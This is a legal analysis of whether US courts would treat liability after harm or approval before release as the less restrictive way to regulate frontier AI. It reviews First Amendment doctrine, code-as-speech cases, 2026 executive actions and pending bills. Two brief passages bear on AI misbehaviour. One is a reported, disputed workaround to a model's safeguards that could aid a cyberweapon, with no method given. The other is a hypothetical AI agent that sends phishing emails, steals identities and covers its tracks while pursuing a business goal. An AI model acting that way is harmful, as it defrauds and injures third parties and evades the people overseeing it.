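# Liability after harm or approval before release: which would US courts treat as the less restrictive way to regulate frontier AI?

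## The question and the legal terms it turns on

A US legislature that wants to reduce the danger from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, can regulate them before release or after they have done harm. A company releases a model by making it available to people outside the company. It can offer hosted access, in which customers use a copy that stays on the company's servers, or publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. Under an approval rule, the company must send its safety tests to an agency and may not release the model until the agency approves. Under a liability rule, the company may release the model whenever it likes, but if someone then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the company must pay for the damage.

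These two laws could prevent the same harm, because a company that expects to pay enough in damages will hold back the models that an agency would have refused. US courts may still treat the laws differently, because the First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges have long been more suspicious of rules that require permission to speak than of rules that penalize speech afterward. If releasing a model counts as speech, a developer can argue that the approval rule is unconstitutional because a liability rule was available and would have restricted less. Whether it counts is an open question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any regime for licensing them should carry First Amendment protections regardless. The dispute is already a practical one. Conner (2026),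 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, uses the term "de facto licensing system" for a federal framework that the administration had not published by mid-October 2026.

### Permission before, punishment after

The distinction between restraint before publication and punishment after it is older than the Constitution. In 16th- and 17th-century England, the government licensed all presses and printers, and nobody could lawfully publish without the approval of a government or church censor, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* (1765–69) greatly influenced early American lawyers, rejected that system. He wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", but that a person who publishes something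 illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity". *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the passage. Blackstone argued that under licensing, the licenser's prejudices would decide every controversy in learning, religion and government, whereas punishment comes only after a fair trial and applies only to the abuse of a freedom.

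The modern terms are prior restraint and subsequent punishment. The facts of *Alexander* show how much depends on legal form. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen stores and theaters dealing in sexually explicit material. A jury found seven of the items on sale obscene and convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offenses. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000, and ordered him to forfeit the businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that the forfeiture was a prior restraint because it stopped the stores from selling lawful material in the future.

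The Court disagreed. It described prior restraints, in words borrowed from Melville Nimmer's treatise, as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications", issued before the communications take place. The forfeiture order did not forbid any future communication or require anyone to get approval for one. Alexander could have opened a new bookstore the next day with money from elsewhere. The order was therefore a subsequent punishment, meaning a criminal penalty, civil penalty or damages award that follows the expression.

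If releasing an AI model is speech, then under this distinction a rule that makes a developer wait thirty days for a permit is a prior restraint, while a damages award that bankrupts the developer is a subsequent punishment. That is slightly odd, since most developers would surely prefer the wait. Justice Kennedy made a related objection in his *Alexander* dissent, arguing that destroying a book and film business along with its whole lawful inventory threatens speech in a way that ordinary fines and jail terms do not. The majority kept the distinction between prior restraint and subsequent punishment and called it critical to First Amendment law.

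Only half of Blackstone's view survives in that law, however. Blackstone also accepted punishment for "seditious" writings, a power that, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone* notes, English kings had long used to silence dissenters. The Supreme Court rejected this narrow view of free speech in 1936, so a law that punishes speech afterwards must still satisfy the First Amendment, though it is easier to defend than a prior restraint. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court has also counted judges' injunctions against future speech, as well as censors' licenses, as prior restraints.

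### Three standards of review

When someone challenges a law on free speech grounds, the judge has to decide how strictly to review it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the options in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.

Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target protected speech because of what it communicates. Judges presume such a law unconstitutional unless the government shows that it is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Very few laws pass, and the Court reasoned in *Paxton* that the test works only if almost every law subjected to it fails.

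Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that regulate speech without regard to its content, and to some laws that burden speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive law that would work.

Courts apply rational-basis review to laws that restrict no protected speech. They uphold such a law if any reasonably conceivable set of facts would give it a rational basis, so in practice the challenger must rule out every plausible justification. Under intermediate and strict scrutiny, the government carries the burden of proof.

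According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Supreme Court has been inconsistent in reviewing laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech incidentally, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational basis. A government defending an approval rule would want courts to treat it as this kind of law, and would call it product safety regulation.

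A recent decision suggests that labeling a law a regulation of conduct is not enough to avoid strict scrutiny. Colorado had banned therapists from trying to change minors' sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the lower courts upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct, subject to minimal scrutiny. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court disagreed in the case of a counselor whose treatment consisted only of talk, and voted 8–1 to send the case back for strict scrutiny, SCOTUSblog reported. The decision does not settle the AI question, because releasing a model is much further from pure talk than counseling is, but a court will look at what the regulated activity consists of.

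### How a milder alternative can defeat a law

A developer challenging an approval rule would use the "least restrictive means" requirement to argue that the legislature should have chosen another measure, such as liability. The alternative must burden speech less and serve the government's purpose about as well. Liability would not burden speech less if the threat of damages kept developers from releasing as many harmless models as a licensing agency would block, and it would not be an adequate substitute if it failed to deter the worst disasters.

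Two cases, both decided 5–4 with the same five justices in the majority, show how courts decide whether one rule is less restrictive than another. The first, *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), arose because imperfect scrambling let pictures and sound from sexually explicit cable channels reach homes that had not subscribed. The law required cable operators either to scramble those channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night hours, which made the channels unavailable for two-thirds of the day. The trial court found a less restrictive option in the same statute, which let a household ask its cable operator to block a channel free of charge.

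The U.S. Supreme Court found that the government had not proved household blocking ineffective. Fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had asked for blocking during the more than a year when it was the only blocking rule in force. That could have meant that blocking was ineffective, that nobody had told subscribers about it, or that few of them minded the stray pictures. When a challenger offers a plausible, less restrictive alternative, the government must prove that it will be ineffective. The evidence here was at best even, and in the Court's phrase, "the tie goes to free expression". A government that defends AI approval by pointing out how rarely anyone has won damages from a developer faces the same problem, because that could mean either that liability fails to deter or that it deters so well that little harm occurs.

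In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed the two questions in turn. The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime, punishable by a $50,000 fine and six months in prison, for commercial websites to knowingly post material "harmful to minors". Sites that checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card, had a defense. The challengers proposed filtering software as an alternative. The Court found that filters clearly burden speech less, because they restrict it at the receiving end, adults can switch them off, and they make no category of speech a crime.

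The Court thought filters might well be more effective than the Act. They catch foreign pages, which one witness estimated made up 40 percent of the harmful material. A commission that Congress had created gave filters effectiveness scores of 7.4 and 6.5, depending on the type, against 5.9 for adult-ID checks and 5.5 for credit cards. The government had shown only that filters miss some harmful pages and block some harmless ones, but it had to show that they were less effective than the Act.

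The two opinions phrase the second question differently, and the difference could matter for AI. Suppose liability would prevent four-fifths of the harm that approval would prevent. A developer could cite *Playboy* to argue that this is hardly "ineffective", while the government could cite *Ashcroft* to argue that being less effective than approval is enough to rule liability out as an alternative. The government's reading seems stronger, since the Court in *Ashcroft* read *Playboy* as applying the same comparative test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004) states the standard in its title.

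Two further points in *Ashcroft* help challengers. First, a restriction does not pass the test merely because it adds something to existing law, since nearly any restriction would. Second, the alternative need not be fully in place already; it was enough that Congress could encourage the use of filters. A developer could therefore propose a well-designed liability statute that no legislature has passed, instead of defending current tort law. The decision is limited as a precedent, though, because it upheld only a preliminary injunction, relied on factual findings from 1999, and left the government free to prove its case at trial. The Volokh Conspiracy doubted that more evidence would change the outcome.

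This analysis assumes that a court would apply strict scrutiny. In *Paxton*, the trial court had blocked the Texas law partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters, the same alternative that prevailed in 2004. The Supreme Court instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means, so the objection that other means would work better failed. If the justices treated an AI approval rule the same way, its defenders could concede that liability is less restrictive and still win.

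### Negligence, strict liability and approval

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, called damages. Most tort claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, uses the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether the company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

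Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. To win a negligence claim, the victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that the system caused their loss.

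*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a licensing and certification process in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may market a product. Its American examples are the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the construction and operation of reactors. Approval places the burden of persuasion on the developer, who must convince an official before anyone is hurt, whereas tort law places it on the victim, who must convince a court afterwards.

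Weil prefers liability, partly because it does not require regulators to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. This policy argument does not establish that liability is less restrictive in the constitutional sense. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that a suit over harm caused entirely by a chatbot's words is itself a content-based restriction, whatever the plaintiff calls it, and should face strict scrutiny.

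### Two doctrines that can apply separately

The presumption against prior restraints and the least-restrictive-means test are different doctrines, though both seem to favor punishment over permission. The Child Online Protection Act punished websites only after they had posted, as Blackstone would have allowed, but it still failed the test because a less restrictive alternative was available. The presumption can also apply without the test. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Alexander* that in nearly all of its prior restraint cases about obscene material, the fault was that officials had seized or restrained the material before any court had found it obscene. The government cannot cure that procedural fault by proving that every alternative is worse.

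An approval rule for AI could face both doctrines if, for instance, the agency refused models because of the ideas in their answers, or neither if courts decide that releasing a model is not speech. Mark and Scher, who want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, predict a middle outcome in which courts treat approval of releases as an "administrative" restraint, which the government may impose if the process protects the applicant. They reserve the heaviest presumption for "classic" prior restraints, such as orders to keep research secret.

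The order in which a judge takes these questions matters. The judge first asks what the law forbids and when, then whether releasing a model is speech and which standard of review applies. If release is speech and the law requires permission for it, the judge next applies the presumption against prior restraints and considers the procedures a licensing scheme needs to overcome it. Only after that does the judge compare liability with approval, asking whether liability burdens speech less and whether it would prevent catastrophic harm as well. A drafter who expects to lose on either point can turn to intermediate designs, such as compulsory insurance, short waiting periods, and orders to withdraw a model already in use.

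## Sorting current proposals by when the government acts

A judge hearing a challenge to an AI law first has to work out what it forbids and when. That means asking what a developer may do before hearing from the government, who decides whether a model is too dangerous, by what standard and how quickly, how a court can review the decision, and what happens if the agency never answers. These questions are more useful than a bill's label, since sponsors tend to call it oversight and opponents tend to call it licensing.

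The Food and Drug Administration's rules show why the effect of an agency's silence matters. A company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so the drug stays off the market for as long as the agency fails to decide. But a company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it submits its plan, unless the agency orders a hold, so the company can proceed if the agency doesn't respond. Only the sales rule is an approval rule, though a newspaper might call either one pre-approval because both require a filing with the agency and a wait.

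The standard officials must apply and the court's role vary just as much. An official who may refuse any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" has far more freedom than one who must find that the model is about to cause fifty deaths. A sponsor's promise of judicial review may mean that the government must persuade a judge before it can stop a release, or that it can stop the release and leave the developer to sue.

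### What the executive branch did in 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI to be approved before release. The federal controls that developers faced in 2026 came from the executive branch, most of them within a period of about ten weeks.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Its elements include classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The window could last up to 30 days, and the law firm Skadden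 advised developers to consider allowing for it in their release schedules (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

Formally, the framework was not a licensing system, because a developer could ignore it and release its model without breaking any rule in the order. The president disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The order also relied on punishment. It directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions, under existing criminal statutes, of people who use AI to break into computers.

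Legally, the disclaimer only prevents officials from citing that section of the order as their authority for a licensing requirement. It does not stop an agency from imposing one under a different law, as the Commerce Department appears to have done ten days later. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reads the disclaimer more broadly and treats the department's action as a stark contradiction of it.

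On June 12, the department sent a letter to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Citing national security, it ordered the company to suspend all access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). TechSpot reported that Fable 5 had been available for three days.

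The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on the export control regulations. These allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

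If Rozenshtein is right, the letter imposed a licensing rule after the models had been released. Foreign nationals could not use the models without a license from the department. The department alone decided whether to grant one, and Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Congress has exempted export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has fewer arguments than usual. The letter was also a halting order, meaning an order to withdraw or suspend a model already in use. Such orders don't fit neatly into either half of Blackstone's distinction, because they come after publication but forbid it from continuing.

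It is very unclear whether export law reaches this far. Weights fit best, because they are a piece of technology that someone could send abroad. But under hosted access the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly the company's foreign staff, not ordinary customers. The regulations also cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and the government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are exports of such information. That theory would invite a free speech challenge more directly than a control on weights, because it restricts information based on its subject. Using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law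 did not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable. By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before the release and which were also present in other public models. A hearing could have tested these accounts, but the department did not have to hold one before the models went offline.

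### Legion's lawsuit

The first reported challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its platform depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement in the meantime. The models were still offline on June 24, so the suspension lasted at least twelve days.

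Legion mainly argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and federal emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. A judge who accepted the statutory argument would not need to decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment, since courts generally avoid constitutional questions when a statute decides the case.

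A suit of this kind can also easily end without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Legion wanted a court to cancel an order. If the department withdraws such an order first, the judge will usually dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to cancel. There are exceptions, such as when the government is likely to do the same thing again. A halting order that lasts a few weeks may therefore end before any court has decided whether it was lawful.

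Anthropic, which had released the models, had the more obvious speech claim, but it stayed out of the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs an agency's goodwill for its next model has a reason not to sue over the last one. This can't fully explain Anthropic's decision, since it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But it may help explain why the free speech question has been tested so little in court.

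### A launch by request, and an unpublished framework

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was ready to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

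Nobody has pointed to a rule that OpenAI would have broken by launching in full on June 26. The delay lasted twelve days, well inside the executive order's 30-day window. On paper, OpenAI was cooperating. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could infer what was expected of it, and that the episode made government approval a regular practice. Courts have sometimes treated this sort of informal pressure as a prior restraint, so the delay could count as one even without a formal order.

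In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, lists what outsiders still did not know in October: which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A secret rule is the hardest kind to sort, because neither a judge nor a developer outside the arrangement can tell what is forbidden by default or what standard officials apply. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly makes one party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models before an election, and leaves the other party's committee out.

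Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have taken it too. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before the June letter arrived. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

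### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), identifies three serious frontier AI bills as of early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer may do before the government acts.

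The MONITOR Act is the clearest approval rule. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, not the government, would test the models. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But a statute would give developers a text to argue about, and a court could hardly accept a defense that the system was voluntary.

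The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-lead. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any substantial later modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would need almost four months to reach the threshold.

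Under that version, every developer above the threshold had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to register, publish a safety framework and submit to an independent audit every year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill as mainly a visibility bill with an emergency power attached. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It is hard to call that an approval rule, because if a model has no standard to meet before release, the developer may presumably release it unless the government steps in.

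The SAFE AI Act is harder to sort. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft goes well beyond emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including deployment within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

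A power to block a release is formally different from a duty to obtain approval, but whether they differ in practice depends on the timing of the tests. The bill imposes a waiting period if a developer may release its model as soon as a fixed testing period ends. But if the developer must hold the model until the evaluators say they have finished, the evaluators can delay the release indefinitely without refusing it, and a court would probably treat the bill as requiring approval.

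The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could make its blocking power harder to defend in court. In *Playboy*, the cable television case, the less restrictive alternative that defeated the law came from another section of the same statute. A developer could likewise argue that Congress had already written a less restrictive liability rule and should have given it a chance to work. The government would answer that Congress adopted both because it thought neither was enough alone. That may well be true, but the government would have to prove it if strict scrutiny applies.

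The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, developers could release models, subject to halting orders, so an early challenge would probably concern those orders rather than the approval-like parts of the bill.

Other proposals let companies release models without approval by default but give the government power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal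 of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, citing Reuters). A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government should have.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would allow a halt only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). A judge in Washington, D.C., would order the halt (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The government would therefore have to go to court first, whereas under the approach in the Senate talks it could block first and leave the company to sue.

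That draft requires an "imminent" threat, which the government could find hard to show even if the long-run danger is large. For example, a model might make it much easier to build a biological weapon, but nobody may be about to build one on the day the model is released. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June letter gives that complaint some support, since the Commerce Department took two models offline in one evening without asking a judge.

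In October, a House Democrat separately floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The table sets the federal actions and the main proposals side by side.

| Measure | Stage in 2026 | What a developer may do by default | Who can stop a model, and on what ground |
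|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2 | Release; early government access of up to 30 days is voluntary | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Commerce Department letter | Sent June 12 | Give no foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, citing national security |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 8 | Formally, release | Nobody formally; OpenAI limited its launch when asked |
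| Voluntary framework | Reportedly finished in early August | Secret | Secret |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July | Release, with a means of shutdown | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Reported in September, no text | Release, under a duty of care | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; the company may sue |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in October | Release | A judge, for an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage |
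| FRONTIER Act, revised | Before Congress by early December | Apparently release, with independent evaluation | The new regulator's power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft released December 2 | Release after government testing, if the model meets federal standards | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders almost at once |
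| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Wait for approval | The new regulator, by withholding approval |

### Two sample statutes

None of these proposals is a clean test case, because the texts are still changing and several combine liability with a power to block. The two approaches are easier to compare using two simplified, hypothetical statutes, one imposing only liability after harm and the other requiring only approval before release.

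The sample approval statute covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act. The developer must get written approval from a federal agency before releasing such a model, either through hosted access or by publishing its weights. The agency has 45 days to decide and may refuse if the model poses an "unacceptable risk" of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage.

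That standard is deliberately loose, to show how a court would handle the vague terms that real bills often leave the agency to define. The dollar figure matches the one in Anthropic's draft, but the danger does not have to be imminent, and the statute defines neither "unacceptable" nor "mass casualties". Two conscientious officials could therefore read the same test results and disagree.

If the agency misses its deadline, the developer still may not release the model, because it has no written approval. The developer can ask a court to order the agency to decide, but that takes time, and the court would normally order only a decision, not an approval. If the agency refuses approval, the developer gets ordinary administrative review. The developer must bring the suit, and the court relies mainly on the record the agency compiled to decide whether the refusal was lawful and reasonable. It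 does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. The ban normally stays in force during the case.

The sample liability statute covers the same models but lets developers release them without permission. If a model causes an event with total losses above $500 million, its developer is strictly liable for all the physical injury and property damage in that event. For smaller events, existing tort law applies, and victims will usually have to prove negligence.

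Suppose a developer finishes a large model and applies for approval on March 1. Under the approval statute, the agency has until April 15 to act, and the model stays private until it does, even if it misses that deadline. Under the liability statute, the developer can release the model on March 1. If an attacker uses it in June to wreck water-treatment plants and causes $800 million in property damage, the developer owes the full amount. If the damage is $400 million, the plant owners have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution.

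The two statutes cover slightly different harms. An attack that froze the payment system for a week could cost businesses $2 billion without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The agency could refuse a model because of that risk, if "damage" includes lost business, but the businesses could recover nothing under the liability statute. A developer who argues that liability is an equally effective alternative would have to propose widening it to cover such losses, or explain why the government's interest does not extend to them.

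If releasing a model is speech, then based on timing alone, the approval statute is a prior restraint, and a damages award under the liability statute would be a subsequent punishment.

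## Whether releasing a model counts as speech, and which test follows

A judge must decide whether releasing a model is speech before comparing approval with liability. If release is not speech, the sample approval statute gets rational-basis review, which it should pass easily. The court would not need to consider whether liability is less restrictive, and the developer would have to make that argument to Congress. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep an untested drug off the market without first proving that damages suits would be inadequate.

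Whether releasing a model counts as speech is a question of coverage, the lawyers' term for whether the First Amendment applies at all. If it does apply, whether the law survives the resulting test is a separate question, called protection. The person challenging the law must show that speech is involved before the government has to justify restricting it.

Whether releasing a model counts as speech may depend on what the rule restricts. A developer that publishes weights releases a file of numbers, while one that offers hosted access provides only the model's outputs. The people who read those outputs have First Amendment rights of their own, even if the model has none. The sample approval statute blocks both kinds of release, so it also prevents outside users from receiving any of the model's outputs.

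### What the code cases decided

The closest precedents concern computer programs. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, such as Python, and other software translates it into object code, the machine language that a computer runs. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided in February 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the three older decisions that lawyers usually cite for the slogan "code is speech". Judge Krause (2026) found them more complicated than the slogan suggests.

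*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) concerned export rules that required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit held that source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, and it also faulted the licensing procedure. It expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it. The court then withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* has no legal force, though it remains influential.

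*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved the same export rules and a professor who wanted to post encryption code on a website. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and treated all source code as protected, whether or not anyone was using it expressively. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court considered the code's function only when choosing the level of scrutiny. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back for a lower court to apply it.

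In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted the source and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit said that code one programmer shares with another is speech, even if it is object code, because a person can learn something from it. It also said that what a program conveys to its user is sometimes speech, but a programmer's commands to a computer never are. The court still upheld the federal ban on such programs under intermediate scrutiny, because the ban applied to the program's ability to decrypt DVDs and not to any information it conveyed.

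The newest rulings concern printable guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2015 it challenged federal export controls that required approval before it posted such files. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, a Texas trial court treated the files as speech for its analysis but found the rule content-neutral, because the rule was aimed at effects on national security. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the rule. A government defending AI approval would cite this decision because the court left a requirement for advance permission in place, but it was a preliminary ruling by one trial court.

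New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued again and lost in the Third Circuit. Judge Krause agreed with the other courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges may not assume it covers the code before them, because code is inherently functional. They must consider the code's technical nature, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. The First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

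The company lost because its complaint lacked detail. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what the files conveyed or which ones the law covered. The trial judge offered the company a chance to add more, and it declined. So the Third Circuit never decided whether gun files are speech, which test applies or whether the law is a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

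An AI developer suing in the Third Circuit would have to be far more specific about who downloads its weights, what researchers learn by studying them and what users write with them. Arguing that weights do nothing until separate software runs them would not be enough. Defense Distributed said much the same about its files, calling them "mere information stores", and the court still found its complaint inadequate.

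Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the appeals courts disagree about the stage at which a court should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and the code's function helps decide whether the government may regulate it. The Third Circuit treats function as a reason to demand more proof before the First Amendment applies at all. The petition places the Second and D.C. Circuits on *Junger*'s side, though nobody disputed coverage in the D.C. case. It also reports that a Florida trial court adopted the Third Circuit's factors two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

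New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response, and the state filed one on November 25, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the justices had not said whether they would take the case. If they took it and extended *Junger* from source code to weights, the government would have to justify an approval rule with evidence, whereas under the Third Circuit's approach a developer could lose before the government had produced any.

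### The dispute over weights

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are functional rather than expressive. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights to make a computer run a model. The article prints a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the list of numbers.

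Rozenshtein also borrows an argument from an article by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who was criticizing *Junger*. Kerr argued that if a new padlock counted as speech because handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it, everything would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself. The Third Circuit relied on the same article.

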